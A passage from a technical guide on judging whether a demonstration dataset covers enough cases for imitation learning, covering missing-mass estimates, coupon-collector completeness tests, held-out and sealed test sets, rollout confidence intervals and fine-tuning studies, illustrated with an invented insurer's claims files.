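Such estimates are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer for a real program. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes testing them on artificial programs for which the answer is known, and recalculating them with different sampling units to see whether the results agree. An insurer could recalculate its figure by file, by handler and by week. It could also use the files from one half of the year to predict how many claims in the other half will be of new types, then compare the prediction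 with the actual count.

### How many demonstrations it takes to see a rare type

A checker may want to know in advance how large a dataset must be to include a type of claim that occurs with a given frequency. If the type makes up a share p of claims, it is absent from n independent demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of including it at least once, this probability must be at most 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), so n must be at least about ln(20)/p, or roughly 3/p.

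| Frequency of the type | Independent demonstrations needed to see it once |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 50,000 | About 150,000 |

The last row describes a type of claim that the invented insurer receives about once a year. With random recording, the insurer would have to record every claim for three years to be reasonably sure of capturing one.

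The experiments on variety and density suggested that one example is rarely enough to learn from. To be 95% sure of getting at least five examples, you need about 9.2/p demonstrations, and for at least ten you need about 15.7/p. The rule also applies to only one type at a time. If 20 types each make up 0.1% of claims, 2,995 files have a 95% chance of including any particular type, but only about a 36% chance of including all 20.

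### The coupon-collector test for driving scenarios

Collecting at least one of every type is known as the coupon collector's problem, because it resembles buying packets of cards until the set is complete. In 2019, Hauer and colleagues turned it into a test of whether a collection of driving scenarios is complete. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the test to recorded traffic. It works like this:

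1. Sort the recorded scenarios into categories and calculate each category's share.
2. Add an imaginary category that the dataset has missed, with a chosen frequency p, and shrink the other shares to make room.
3. Simulate drawing scenarios at random until every category, including the imaginary one, has come up, and note the number of draws.
4. Repeat this many times and find the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the simulations.

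If the dataset has at least that many scenarios, the test treats it as complete, with 95% confidence, for categories more common than p.

The recordings came from a drone above German motorways. Each scenario lasts three seconds and includes up to nine vehicles. Roßberg and colleagues trained a neural network to group the scenarios into 64, 128 or 256 categories. When given 256, it used 253. Hauer and colleagues had used artificial data with 15 or 45 categories.

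| Categories | Scenarios needed, p = 0.001 | Scenarios needed, p = 0.0001 | Scenarios needed, p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (artificial) | 2,991 | 29,996 | 332,544 |
| 45 (artificial) | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |
| The 3/p rule | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

The training set has 9,841 scenarios. For p = 0.001, that is more than twice what the test requires with 64 categories, but only about a third of what it requires with 128.

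A calculation that isn't in the paper suggests why the requirement jumps. If a category contains only one of the 9,841 scenarios, its estimated frequency is 1 in 9,841. By the 3/p rule, drawing it again with 95% confidence takes about 3 × 9,841, or 29,523 scenarios, which is close to the 29,986 in the table. Two such categories would raise the requirement to about 36,200, close to the figure for 253 categories.

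Whenever a category appears only once, the coupon-collector test requires a dataset about three times the size of the existing one, however large that is. Collecting more data may not satisfy the test, because the larger dataset may contain new categories that appear only once. For the same data, with one category seen once among 9,841 scenarios, the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is only about 0.01%. The coupon-collector test is much stricter because it requires every category to appear, however little traffic it represents. For the invented claims, with 18 types seen once, the test would require about 5,900 files.

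Before running the test, Roßberg and colleagues also balanced their data so that roughly a third of the scenarios led to a lane change to the left, a third to a lane change to the right and a third to staying in lane. On a real motorway, most vehicles stay in lane most of the time. A frequency of 0.001 in this dataset is therefore not one in a thousand on the road, and collecting rare lane changes could take many more hours of ordinary driving than one would calculate from the table. The researchers also describe their results as approximations, because the precision they wanted would have required trillions of simulations and they ran 100,000.

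### From missing mass to lost performance

Missing mass also limits how well behaviour cloning can do. In their work on the limits of imitation learning, Rajaraman and colleagues considered an expert who always acts the same way in a given situation. A learner can copy this expert exactly in every situation that appears in the demonstrations, so it can make mistakes only in the others. Its average error rate per step is at most the missing mass.

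If there are |S| possible situations and N demonstrations, a situation with probability p adds p(1 − p)^N to the expected missing mass. This is small for common situations, because the demonstrations almost certainly include them, and small for very rare ones, because they hardly ever occur. It is largest when p is about 1/N, but still less than 4/(9N), so the expected missing mass is at most 4|S|/(9N). As the first section explained, an error rate e can cause a loss of up to eH² over a task of H steps. Substituting the bound on the missing mass for e gives an expected loss at most of order |S|H²/N.

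Suppose an invented claim can be in any of 80 situations at each step. The table uses the task lengths from the first section.

| Type of claim (invented figures) | Steps | Upper limit on expected steps lost with 1,000 demonstrations | Demonstrations needed to bring the limit down to one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 5 | 0.9 | About 900 |
| Disputed | 15 | 8 | 8,000 |
| Suspected fraud | 40 | 40 (no guarantee) | About 57,000 |

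These numbers are rough. The calculation treats every situation as unrelated to the others, but a neural network may handle an unseen situation correctly because it resembles a recorded one. The calculation may also undercount situations, since a language model agent's situation includes everything that has happened so far in the file, so there could be far more than 80. The formula is more useful for comparisons. In the worst case, doubling the number of situations doubles the number of demonstrations required, and doubling the length of the task quadruples it.

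Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no learner can do better than this in the worst case by constructing a task with one common situation and many rare ones. Each rare situation has a probability of 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of demonstrations. The expert's action keeps the run going, and any other action ends all further reward. Each rare situation has more than a one-in-three chance of being absent from the demonstrations, and a learner that meets an absent one can only guess.

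Letting the learner query the expert while it acts doesn't help in this task, because any departure from the expert's action leads to a dead end where there is nothing left to learn. The learner does best by following the expert every time, which produces the same information as N ordinary demonstrations. But this task is a worst case. In the software-repair experiments described earlier, a wrong step was usually reversible, and results improved when the stronger model supplied the right action during the learner's own runs. Foster and colleagues also note that interactive learning can still help when the right rule varies from step to step.

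The worst-case loss is smaller if the learner knows exactly how each action changes the situation, as a robot with an accurate simulator might. For this case, Rajaraman and colleagues propose an algorithm that splits the demonstrations in half. It copies the expert in situations that the first half covers. Elsewhere, it looks for actions that would lead to the same situations as the expert's runs in the second half. Its loss grows in proportion to H^1.5 instead of H², a difference of about a factor of six for a 40-step task. An insurer is unlikely to have a simulator that predicts how customers and fraudsters will respond, so the algorithm would help robots more than claims agents.

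### When the demonstrations aren't a random sample

All these estimates assume that each demonstration is an independent draw from the cases the system will meet. If two handlers had each recorded the same 500 invented claims, every type would appear at least twice and the estimated missing mass would be zero, however many types were missing. Many recordings from one drive or one kitchen also hide missing types, though less obviously. It is safer to count the types that appear in only one independent unit, such as one handler's files. If the 1,000 files come from 50 handlers and 30 types appear in the files of only one handler, another handler's files should contain about 0.6 new types on average.

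Chang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in real data. They took all the tweets two celebrities posted over several years, randomly split each person's tweets in half, and used one half to predict what share of the words in the other half would be new. The actual share was far above the interval. One explanation they suggest is that some topics are popular only briefly and appear in a single tweet.

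Biased collection causes a different error, because the estimate applies only to the process that produced the recordings. For the invented insurer, the checker can correct part of this error by estimating the missing mass for each class of claim and weighting each estimate by that class's share of the reference sample.

| Class (invented figures) | Files | Types seen once | Missing mass within the class | Share of real work | Contribution to the total |
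|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 4 | 0.4% | 70% | 0.3% |
| Disputed | 80 | 6 | 7.5% | 20% | 1.5% |
| Suspected fraud | 20 | 8 | 40% | 10% | 4.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 18 | | 100% | 5.8% |

The estimate rises from 1.8% to 5.8%, or about 2,900 claims a year, and most of it now comes from fraud. It is also much less certain, since the approximate interval for the missing mass within fraud runs from 3% to 77% if three types of fraud appear twice. The estimate is probably still too low, because the 60-day rule left only unusually quick fraud files. No correction of this kind can account for claims that had no chance of being recorded, such as frauds that nobody detected.

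Collectors can also distort the estimate by deliberately looking for new types, or by using software to generate demonstrations from earlier ones. Avestimehr and colleagues analyse systems that generate material, check it, and retrain on whatever passes. They show that the Good-Turing estimate then measures only how varied the latest batch is, not how much remains undiscovered. If a generator kept producing variations on ten familiar tasks, almost no type would appear only once, so the estimated missing mass would be close to zero even though the generator's range was narrow.

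### When the types are too coarse

Like coverage, the estimate depends on how finely the checker divides the cases.

| Rule for dividing the 1,000 files (invented figures) | Types seen | Types seen once | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, disputed or suspected fraud | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| The rule used in this section | 62 | 18 | 1.8% |
| Also by document, channel and region | 400 | 150 | 15% |
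| Every file is its own type | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

A low figure therefore means little unless the rule comes with it.

Counting categories can miss new kinds of scenario when the grouping is automatic. The network that Roßberg and colleagues used assigns each scenario to the nearest of a fixed number of categories, so even a completely new kind of scenario would go into the existing category it most resembled.

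Labelling errors also affect the estimates, since one misfiled routine claim can create a type that appears once. The Good-Turing and Chao1 estimates depend on very few files, so the checker can reread them. In the invented dataset, these are the 18 files whose types appear once and the 18 files that make up the nine types seen twice. Checking the other 964 files for more examples of those types takes longer, but a text search may find most of them.

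### Rare types with grave consequences

Missing mass measures how often unseen types occur, not how much harm they do. Suppose that 890 of the 900 unseen claims a year are oddities that cost $100 each to mishandle, and ten are organised frauds that cost $200,000 each (invented figures). The oddities cost $89,000 in total and the frauds $2 million, so the frauds make up about 1% of the missing mass but about 96% of the loss.

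One remedy is to estimate the missing mass of dangerous types separately, which is what Bubeck and colleagues designed their version of the estimator to do. In their example, a power grid has more than 100,000 possible faults, a few of which could cause a widespread blackout, and operators have only minutes to find those few by simulation. The estimator counts only the dangerous types that have appeared once. If experts judge 5 of the 18 types the insurer has seen once to be dangerous, the estimate is about 0.5%, or 250 claims a year. The guaranteed margin is still 16 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful here.

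Bubeck and colleagues also use the estimate to choose which source of cases to sample next. For each source, their algorithm estimates the missing mass of dangerous types and adds a margin that shrinks as the source supplies more cases. It then draws the next case from the source with the highest total. They prove that this does nearly as well as the best possible strategy when no two sources share a dangerous type, and in their experiments it also performed well when some did. An insurer could treat its motor desk, home desk and fraud unit as sources. If it had 20 files from the fraud unit and hundreds from each of the others, the algorithm would almost certainly draw the next case from the fraud unit.

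A decision may also depend on a single type. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that results about missing mass apply to the total of all unseen types, not to any one of them. For a type chosen in advance, a checker can reverse the 3/p rule. If the type is absent from n independent demonstrations, its frequency is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,000 random files, the limit is 0.3%, so a sample with no staged burglaries would be consistent with up to 150 a year. When experts already know that such a type exists, asking an investigator to demonstrate it takes much less effort than waiting for it to turn up in a random sample.

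## Testing the trained system on held-out cases

A held-out test measures how a trained system handles cases that its developers kept out of training. The easiest way to get these is to set aside a random fifth of the demonstrations. This can expose a system that has only memorised its training files, but any kind of case missing from the whole dataset will also be missing from the test. If none of the 1,000 invented claims files contains a staged burglary, neither the 800 training files nor the 200 test files will contain one. The agent won't learn to handle staged burglaries, and its test score won't be lower as a result.

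Types that appear in only one file are a partial exception. The dataset has 18 of them, and about four should land in the test set by chance. The agent's results on these hint at how it handles unfamiliar types, but four files are too few to measure this reliably.

A random split can also inflate the system's test score by putting near-copies on both sides. If the developer splits individual steps instead of whole files, the agent may train on steps 5 and 7 of a claim and be tested on step 6. Separating two claims from one customer, or two recordings from one kitchen, causes a milder form of the same problem. Keeping everything from one customer or one kitchen on the same side helps prevent this.

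### Holding out a whole group

A developer can instead hold out every demonstration that shares some feature. Different features expose different weaknesses.

| What the developer holds out | Weakness the test can reveal | Example from the invented claims |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstrator | Reliance on one person's habits or private knowledge | The handler who worked on 14 of the 20 frauds |
| One site | Reliance on local conditions | One regional office |
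| The latest period | Changes in rules, customers or equipment | The last three months of files |
| One value of a factor | Failure to extend the skill to a new condition | All paper claims |
| One whole task | Failure to carry the skill over to new work | All disputed claims |

Each of these splits creates an artificial gap and measures how well the system copes with it. An agent that handles paper claims after training only on phone and online ones may also cope with a channel that the insurer never recorded. But the insurer can't hold out staged burglaries, because its dataset contains none. Holding out a large group can also leave too little training data. Without the busiest fraud handler's files, only six frauds remain for training, and a poor result might just be due to that small number.

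The choice of split can change which system looks better. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) compared robot policies trained from scratch on a single task with policies trained first on hundreds of tasks and then on the task in question. On 16 simulated tasks, the policies with the broader training were clearly better on only three under ordinary conditions, but on ten when conditions differed from those in training.

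Readers of test results need to know what the developers held out. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) proposes that every evaluation of a robot hand list the held-out objects, tasks, sites and hands, along with any possible overlap with training.

### What one overall score hides

Suppose the insurer's trained agent has a true success rate of 98% on routine claims, 80% on disputed ones and 50% on suspected fraud.

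| Class (invented figures) | Success rate | Share of demonstrations | Share of real work | Files in a random hold-out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 98% | 90% | 70% | 180 |
| Disputed | 80% | 8% | 20% | 16 |
| Suspected fraud | 50% | 2% | 10% | 4 |
| Overall | | 95.6% | 89.6% | 200 |

The overall rates are averages weighted by each share. A random hold-out has the same mix as the demonstrations, so the agent would score about 95.6% on it but get only 89.6% right in real work. With 50,000 claims a year, the insurer would expect 2,200 mistakes but get 5,200.

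Reweighting the results by the real shares corrects the mix of cases, but the estimate for fraud would still come from about four files. If the agent gets two of the four right, an exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate on fraud runs from roughly 7% to 93%, so it could be nearly useless on fraud or very good at it.

### A sealed test set from real work

A new reference sample, drawn from real work as independently as the first, is a better test set. The first sample's 500 claims aren't ideal because the checker has already used them to look for gaps, and the insurer may have collected new demonstrations to match them.

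It also makes sense to choose how many cases of each class to include instead of sampling at random. With 100 routine claims, 100 disputed claims and 100 suspected frauds, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for fraud and, after weighting each class by its real share of claims, about 2.7 points for the overall rate. A random sample of 300 real claims would contain only about 30 suspected frauds, with a margin of 18 points for fraud and 3.5 overall. However, finding 100 suspected frauds means sorting through about 1,000 real claims.

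A test set loses its value when developers tune the system to it, even if they never train on it. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of an agent that are each correct 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. On a 200-case test, chance alone would probably lift the best score to about 85%. If the team picks that version, its reported score will overstate the agent's ability by about five points.

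Sealing the set limits this:

1. Someone outside the training team draws the cases and stores them where the developers can't read them.
2. Experts write down the acceptable responses before they see any output from the system.
3. The keeper removes cases that closely match a training file or come from the same customer.
4. The developers use a separate set for everyday decisions, such as when to stop training.
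5. The keeper logs every run on the sealed set and returns only scores, by class, and not the individual cases.
6. Once the developers have studied its failures, the keeper retires the set and draws a new one.

Software can partly enforce the separation between training and held-out data. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, used a scoring program that does not run if a held-out recording appears in the model's training set.

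### Recorded steps and real runs

Given a good set of cases, there are two ways to score the system. The one that takes less work is to show the system each recorded situation and compare its action with the expert's. The other is a rollout, in which the system acts on its own and each action affects the situation it faces next.

Recorded steps are a poor substitute for rollouts in claims handling because the customer's replies in a file respond to the handler's questions. If the agent asks for a different document, the file won't include the customer's reply. Averaging over steps can also mislead. An agent that matches the handler on 38 of the 40 steps in a fraud file scores 95%, but on the other two it may have approved the payment and failed to refer the claim. The insurer could run rollouts with staff playing the customers and real payments blocked.

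Cowling measured how well scores on recorded steps predict success on a real robot. A low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. He held out 25 of the 225 demonstrations, choosing them evenly from the nine recording sessions. He trained on sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 of the rest, with each set containing all the smaller ones. He trained four policies. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned from scratch, while SmolVLA and π0.5 had been pretrained on other data. He also trained Diffusion Policy on a copy of the demonstrations that left out the idle moments before the operator first moved.

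He then compared the errors of 82 trained policies on the held-out demonstrations with their success in 930 rollouts. The error is the average difference between the policy's action and the operator's. A useful error measure should have a rank correlation with success close to −1.

| Policy | Models | Error against success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among models with the same number of demonstrations |
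|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 20 | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | 20 | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | 15 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 10 | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | 10 | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The correlations in the first two columns are almost the same, so the first column is less encouraging than it looks. More demonstrations reduced the error and raised the success rate, so the two moved together. The error gave no further information about which model would do better, and none of the correlations in the last column is distinguishable from chance.

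With 200 demonstrations, policies with lower error tended to succeed less (the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90). Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error and succeeded in 3 of its 110 rollouts. This pattern is partly an artefact, because Cowling scored each policy over the number of steps it executes before planning again, which ranged from 24 to 100, and errors grow with distance into the future.

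The main cause was that the policies often never started moving, a failure that no demonstration contains. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy never moved the arm from its resting position in 96% of its rollouts, and SmolVLA failed to start in 47%. Demonstrations begin with an idle moment when holding still is correct, so a policy that tends to freeze scores well on those frames. Trimming them raised success from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70, although the error on held-out demonstrations got slightly worse. Among the rollouts in which SmolVLA did start, its error predicted success well (correlation −0.81).

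The held-out recordings were also made in the same light as the training demonstrations, so testing on them did not reveal how the policy would perform in dimmer light. Cowling ran the rollouts in a dimmer room, where untrimmed Diffusion Policy started in 2 of 50. When he tried brighter light with the same models, it started in 16 of 50.

He also located the balls in every recording, so that the nearest-demonstration distance could be measured physically. The median distance from a held-out ball to the nearest training ball fell from 19 mm with 12 demonstrations to 12 mm with 50 and 5 mm with 200. As the dataset grew, the held-out cases became more like the training cases, and the error fell. Placements further from the training balls failed more often, but among models with the same number of demonstrations the link was weak and could have been chance. The study covers one task on one arm,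 and most models had only ten rollouts, so its individual figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

### When scores on recorded steps are useful

Other teams have reported a close link between scores on held-out recordings and robot performance. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video of people using their hands, then tuned each one on robot demonstrations. As the hours of video increased, validation loss (the training penalty computed on held-out recordings) fell along an almost perfectly regular curve, and the robot completed more of its tasks. *UniWAM* (2026) reported the same pattern between 250 and 5,000 hours.

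These results don't contradict Cowling's. In both studies, the models were trained on different amounts of data, and Cowling also found that error falls and success rises with more data. Neither comparison shows that one could use the loss to pick the better of two models trained on the same recordings.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, improved the error measure. A robot spends much of each run moving between places, where many paths are acceptable, so they had an AI agent watch each recording and mark the short stretches where precision matters, such as closing the gripper on a bottle. They computed the error only in those stretches and allowed for small differences in timing. Over 27 simulated models, the rank correlation between error and success improved from −0.61 to −0.87.

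In one comparison of five models trained on 20% to 100% of the data, the ordinary error tended to be higher for the more successful models, with a correlation of +0.90 between error and success. The restricted error had a correlation of −0.70. On tasks absent from training, the correlations were −0.36 for the ordinary error and −0.69 for the restricted error. Huang and colleagues attribute these low figures partly to the many models that rarely succeeded and so were hard to rank. They recommend the restricted error for choosing quickly between versions, not as a replacement for rollouts. An insurer could apply the idea by scoring only the steps at which the agent pays, refuses or refers a claim.

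### How many rollouts a success rate needs

Robot studies often report 10 to 20 real rollouts per condition without confidence intervals, according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which used ten trials for each of its results, prints the intervals that go with them. It uses the Wilson formula, in which p is the observed success rate, n the number of rollouts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

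[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

| Observed success rate | 95% interval with 10 rollouts | 95% interval with 100 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% to 76% | 40% to 60% |
| 80% | 49% to 94% | 71% to 87% |
| 100% | 72% to 100% | 96% to 100% |

The Wilson interval is narrower than the exact one for very small samples. For two successes in four trials, it runs from 15% to 85%. Gao and colleagues point out that the exact interval for 20 successes out of 20 has a lower limit of 83.2%. A perfect score on 20 rollouts is therefore consistent with a true failure rate of one in six.

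Estimating a success rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 rollouts when the rate is near 50%. *RoboLab* (2026) and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) both arrive at this figure. Halving the margin takes four times as many rollouts. The 3/p rule from the previous section applies to claims that failures are rare. A test of 59 rollouts with no failures supports a claim of at least 95% success, and a test of 299 with no failures supports a claim of at least 99%.

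Comparing two policies takes more rollouts than evaluating one. Gao and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 rollouts of each policy, which is the standard result for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which two policies with 20 rollouts each differed by 18 points, yet there was still more than a one-in-ten chance that the worse-looking policy was the better one. The TRI LBM Team used 50 real or 200 simulated rollouts per task, policy and condition. In its real-world comparisons, the person running a trial didn't know which policy was in control.

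Averaging over many tasks makes the overall score more precise, but less than one might hope. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) ran 50 rollouts on each of 54 task variants and repeatedly drew six per variant from the results, for 324 rollouts per draw. The overall score averaged 34.6 points, but in 95% of the draws it fell between 30.7 and 38.5.

Sequential tests can reduce the work of evaluation by letting an evaluator check results as they arrive and stop once the difference is clear. They correct for the repeated checks, because stopping at a favourable moment would otherwise produce too many false findings. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* reports that one such test needed up to 32% fewer rollouts than earlier procedures, and that tests using partial credit cut the work by up to 70% compared with a fixed number of rollouts. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops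 a sequential method that uses partial credit.

These intervals apply only to the conditions the rollouts sample. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a success rate as an average over a stated range of environments, with each test environment drawn independently. A hundred rollouts in one kitchen give a precise estimate for that kitchen only. An adaptive search can find rare failures with fewer runs, but the share of its runs that fail does not estimate how often the system fails in use.

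### What fine-tuned language models learn

Fine-tuning continues the training of a language model on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning on demonstrations is a form of behaviour cloning. Researchers had reported that fine-tuned models memorise their examples and fail when the task changes. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) traced much of this failure to a gap in the demonstrations, which all used the same instructions.

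One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training puzzles had a small grid and one box, and the commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". The researchers then tested the models with renamed commands, such as 1 for up, and with harder puzzles. The table gives the success rates for one of their two models.

| Training demonstrations | Familiar puzzles | Commands renamed as numbers | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid and two boxes |
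|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed commands, answers only | 98% | 0% | 64% | 35% | 19% |
| Varied commands, answers only | 91% | 89% | 53% | 33% | 9% |
| Fixed commands, with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 53% | 57% | 28% |
| Varied commands, with reasoning | 100% | 98% | 74% | 58% | 40% |

The model scored 0% in the first row because it ignored the instruction, but it could still solve the puzzles. When Lin and colleagues told it to use numbers but scored its answers by the old words, it succeeded 93% of the time. It ignored the instruction because nothing in training had depended on reading it. Demonstrations with randomly chosen words for the four directions fixed this.

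Writing out reasoning before each answer helped with harder puzzles, mainly those with two boxes, but varying the instructions didn't. In the other task, an arithmetic card game, combining varied instructions with reasoning brought the success rate to 93% when the picture cards had a new value, but only to 29% when the player had five cards instead of four.

The study covers only two tasks and two models. Lin and colleagues also reported the version of each model with the best average on these same tests, which probably makes the scores somewhat too high, but an improvement from 0% to 89% is far too large for that choice to explain.

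An insurer's dataset could easily have the same gap. If all 1,000 invented files begin with the instruction to refer payments above $5,000, the agent may learn the amount and ignore the instruction. Lowering the limit to $3,000 would then not change which payments it refers. Testing with several different limits would reveal this, but a random hold-out would not, because every file in it would also have the $5,000 limit.

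*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier study often cited as evidence that imitation teaches only style. The researchers fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. They tested these models on 255 held-out prompts, after removing prompts that closely resembled training examples. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and habit of answering in lists, but they often got facts wrong, and raters without specialist knowledge missed the errors.

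The researchers also trained models on 6,000 examples of one narrow skill, answering factual questions like those in the Natural Questions benchmark.

| Training data | Smaller model's score on Natural Questions | Larger model's score |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation data | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Examples aimed at factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The models improved at skills their training data covered, but where the data hardly covered a skill, they copied only the style. Later work supports this narrower reading. The fine-tuned models in the software-repair experiments learned to fix real bugs, and Lin and colleagues' models solved harder puzzles than any in their training data. The 2023 models were much weaker than current ones, so the size of their gap with ChatGPT is mainly of historical interest.

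### Whether the data or the learner is to blame

A test measures the trained system's performance, which depends on more than the demonstration dataset. Suppose the invented agent handles 85 of 100 home frauds correctly, although all its fraud demonstrations involve cars. The underlying language model's original training data may have included descriptions of staged burglaries. The dataset still lacks demonstrations of home fraud, and another insurer that trained a weaker model on the same files could get a much worse result.

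In Cowling's experiment, ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts and π0.5 in 16 of 40 with the same 12 demonstrations. The difference must therefore come from the learners, and the likely reason is π0.5's earlier training on other robot data.

Failure can be just as misleading as success, because the demonstrations may not be at fault. In one of the TRI LBM Team's simulated tasks, turning a cup upside down, the policy with broad earlier training succeeded in only a third of rollouts. The robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 rollouts, but this freezing disappeared under changed conditions. A policy trained from scratch on that task's demonstrations did substantially better, so the demonstrations contained enough to learn from.

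The training method also affects how well the system does on held-out cases. *What Should SFT Learn?* (Gu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the demonstrations the same but gave more weight in training to words that became easier to predict once the model had seen the task. On mathematics and programming tests, this did better than ordinary fine-tuning, particularly on hard problems. Someone who had tested only the ordinary version might have blamed the demonstrations for failures that a different training method could avoid.

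A few cheap comparisons can narrow down the cause before anyone collects more data:

- Test the model before it trains on the demonstrations. If it already handles home fraud, its later success shows nothing about the dataset.
- Test the trained agent on its own training files. If it fails on fraud files it has seen, the cause may be the training method, or a cue that the recording lacks. Success there proves little, since Cowling's models fitted 12 demonstrations almost perfectly and still mostly failed on the robot.
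- Train a different model on the same files. If one model succeeds and another fails, the files alone can't explain the failure.

### Adding demonstrations and retraining

The most direct way to separate the causes is to fill the suspected gap and train again. Suppose the insurer collects 60 demonstrations of home fraud and tests three versions of its agent on 100 sealed home-fraud cases. The table shows two possible results.

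| Training files (invented figures) | Success if the gap was the cause | Success if something else was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The original 1,000 | 30% | 30% |
| The original 1,000 and 60 more routine claims | 31% | 31% |
| The original 1,000 and 60 home frauds | 75% | 34% |

The second row controls for the effect of adding files and retraining. In the first outcome, home-fraud files clearly helped where routine files didn't. A version with 60 more car frauds would show whether the agent needed home fraud in particular or more fraud of any kind. In the second outcome, the rise to 34% is within the margin of error. The learner may be unable to use the files, or investigators may rely on something the files don't record.

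The insurer should train each version several times, because training is partly random. Cowling trained SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations, and the four models started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts.

In Gudibande and colleagues' results, too, only the targeted examples raised the models' scores, so the lack of such examples was one cause of the poor result. But it can't be the only cause, since missing examples don't explain why the broad collection made the model worse than it was with no imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that the data's conversational style conflicted with what the benchmark required.

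Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, turned this kind of experiment into a method for deciding what to record next. They start with demonstrations that each vary one factor, such as the lighting, the table texture or the position of the object. For each factor or pair of factors, they remove its demonstrations, add them back in stages, train a policy at each stage and measure its success in new environments. They then fit a curve to the results:

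success rate = 1 − a × (n + m)^b

Here n is the number of demonstrations that vary the factor, m is the number of other demonstrations, and a and b are fitted constants, with b negative. If a policy fails 40% of the time with 100 demonstrations in total and 30% with 200, each doubling cuts the failure rate by a quarter, so the predicted rate with 400 is 22.5%. The factor with the steepest curve is the one most worth recording.

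In simulation, with about 4,000 trials per policy, 100 extra demonstrations chosen this way gave an average success rate of 66.9%. Dividing them equally among the factors gave 55.4%. Gains on real robots reached 26 points, but each policy had only about 15 trials there, so those figures are much less certain. Zha and colleagues also warn that the predictions become less accurate for large additions.

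On the real robot, demonstrations with new lighting, textures and other visual changes kept improving the policy, while further variation in the positions of the robot and the objects added little. The researchers conclude that the original data already captured positions well. That is a reasonable reading, but a flat curve can have other causes:

- The new demonstrations may come from the same source as the old ones and have the same gaps.
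- The learner may be unable to use what the new demonstrations contain.
- The test may lack the cases that the system would fail on.
- The missing cases may be too rare to affect the average.

The last cause is easy to underestimate. If staged burglaries make up 0.3% of the invented insurer's claims, an agent that gets all of them wrong loses only 0.3 percentage points overall. No realistic test of the overall rate would detect that loss, and the learning curve would look flat even though the demonstrations still had a gap. The missing-mass estimate can at least indicate how many claims belong to types that nobody recorded.

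In the software-repair experiment in the first section, a flat curve was misleading, because a different kind of recording still raised the success rate. An insurer whose curve has flattened could likewise add 60 files from a new source, such as another company's fraud unit, and also test on sealed cases from that source. If the score rises, the old source had run out of new material before the agent had learned the whole skill.

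## Checking whether the demonstrations settle what to do in new cases

A dataset can include every situation type on a checker's list and still fit several rules for how to act. These rules agree on every recorded case and differ only on unrecorded ones. Training produces a policy that follows one of these rules, and a held-out test drawn from the same demonstrations can't show whether it is the rule the expert follows.

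Suppose handlers referred 20 of the invented claims files to an investigator. In all 20, the customer had changed the bank details during the claim and held the policy for less than three months. In the other 980 files, neither was true. At least four different rules for when to refer a claim would fit all 1,000 files.

| Rule (invented) | Neither sign | New bank details only | Recent policy only | Both signs |
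|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer if the bank details changed | Don't refer | Refer | Don't refer | Refer |
| Refer if the policy is recent | Don't refer | Don't refer | Refer | Refer |
| Refer if either is true | Don't refer | Refer | Refer | Refer |
| Refer only if both are true | Don't refer | Don't refer | Don't refer | Refer |

An agent that followed any of these rules would match all 1,000 files and score 100% on a random hold-out. If 3% of the insurer's 50,000 annual claims have exactly one of the signs, the choice of rule affects up to 1,500 claims a year.

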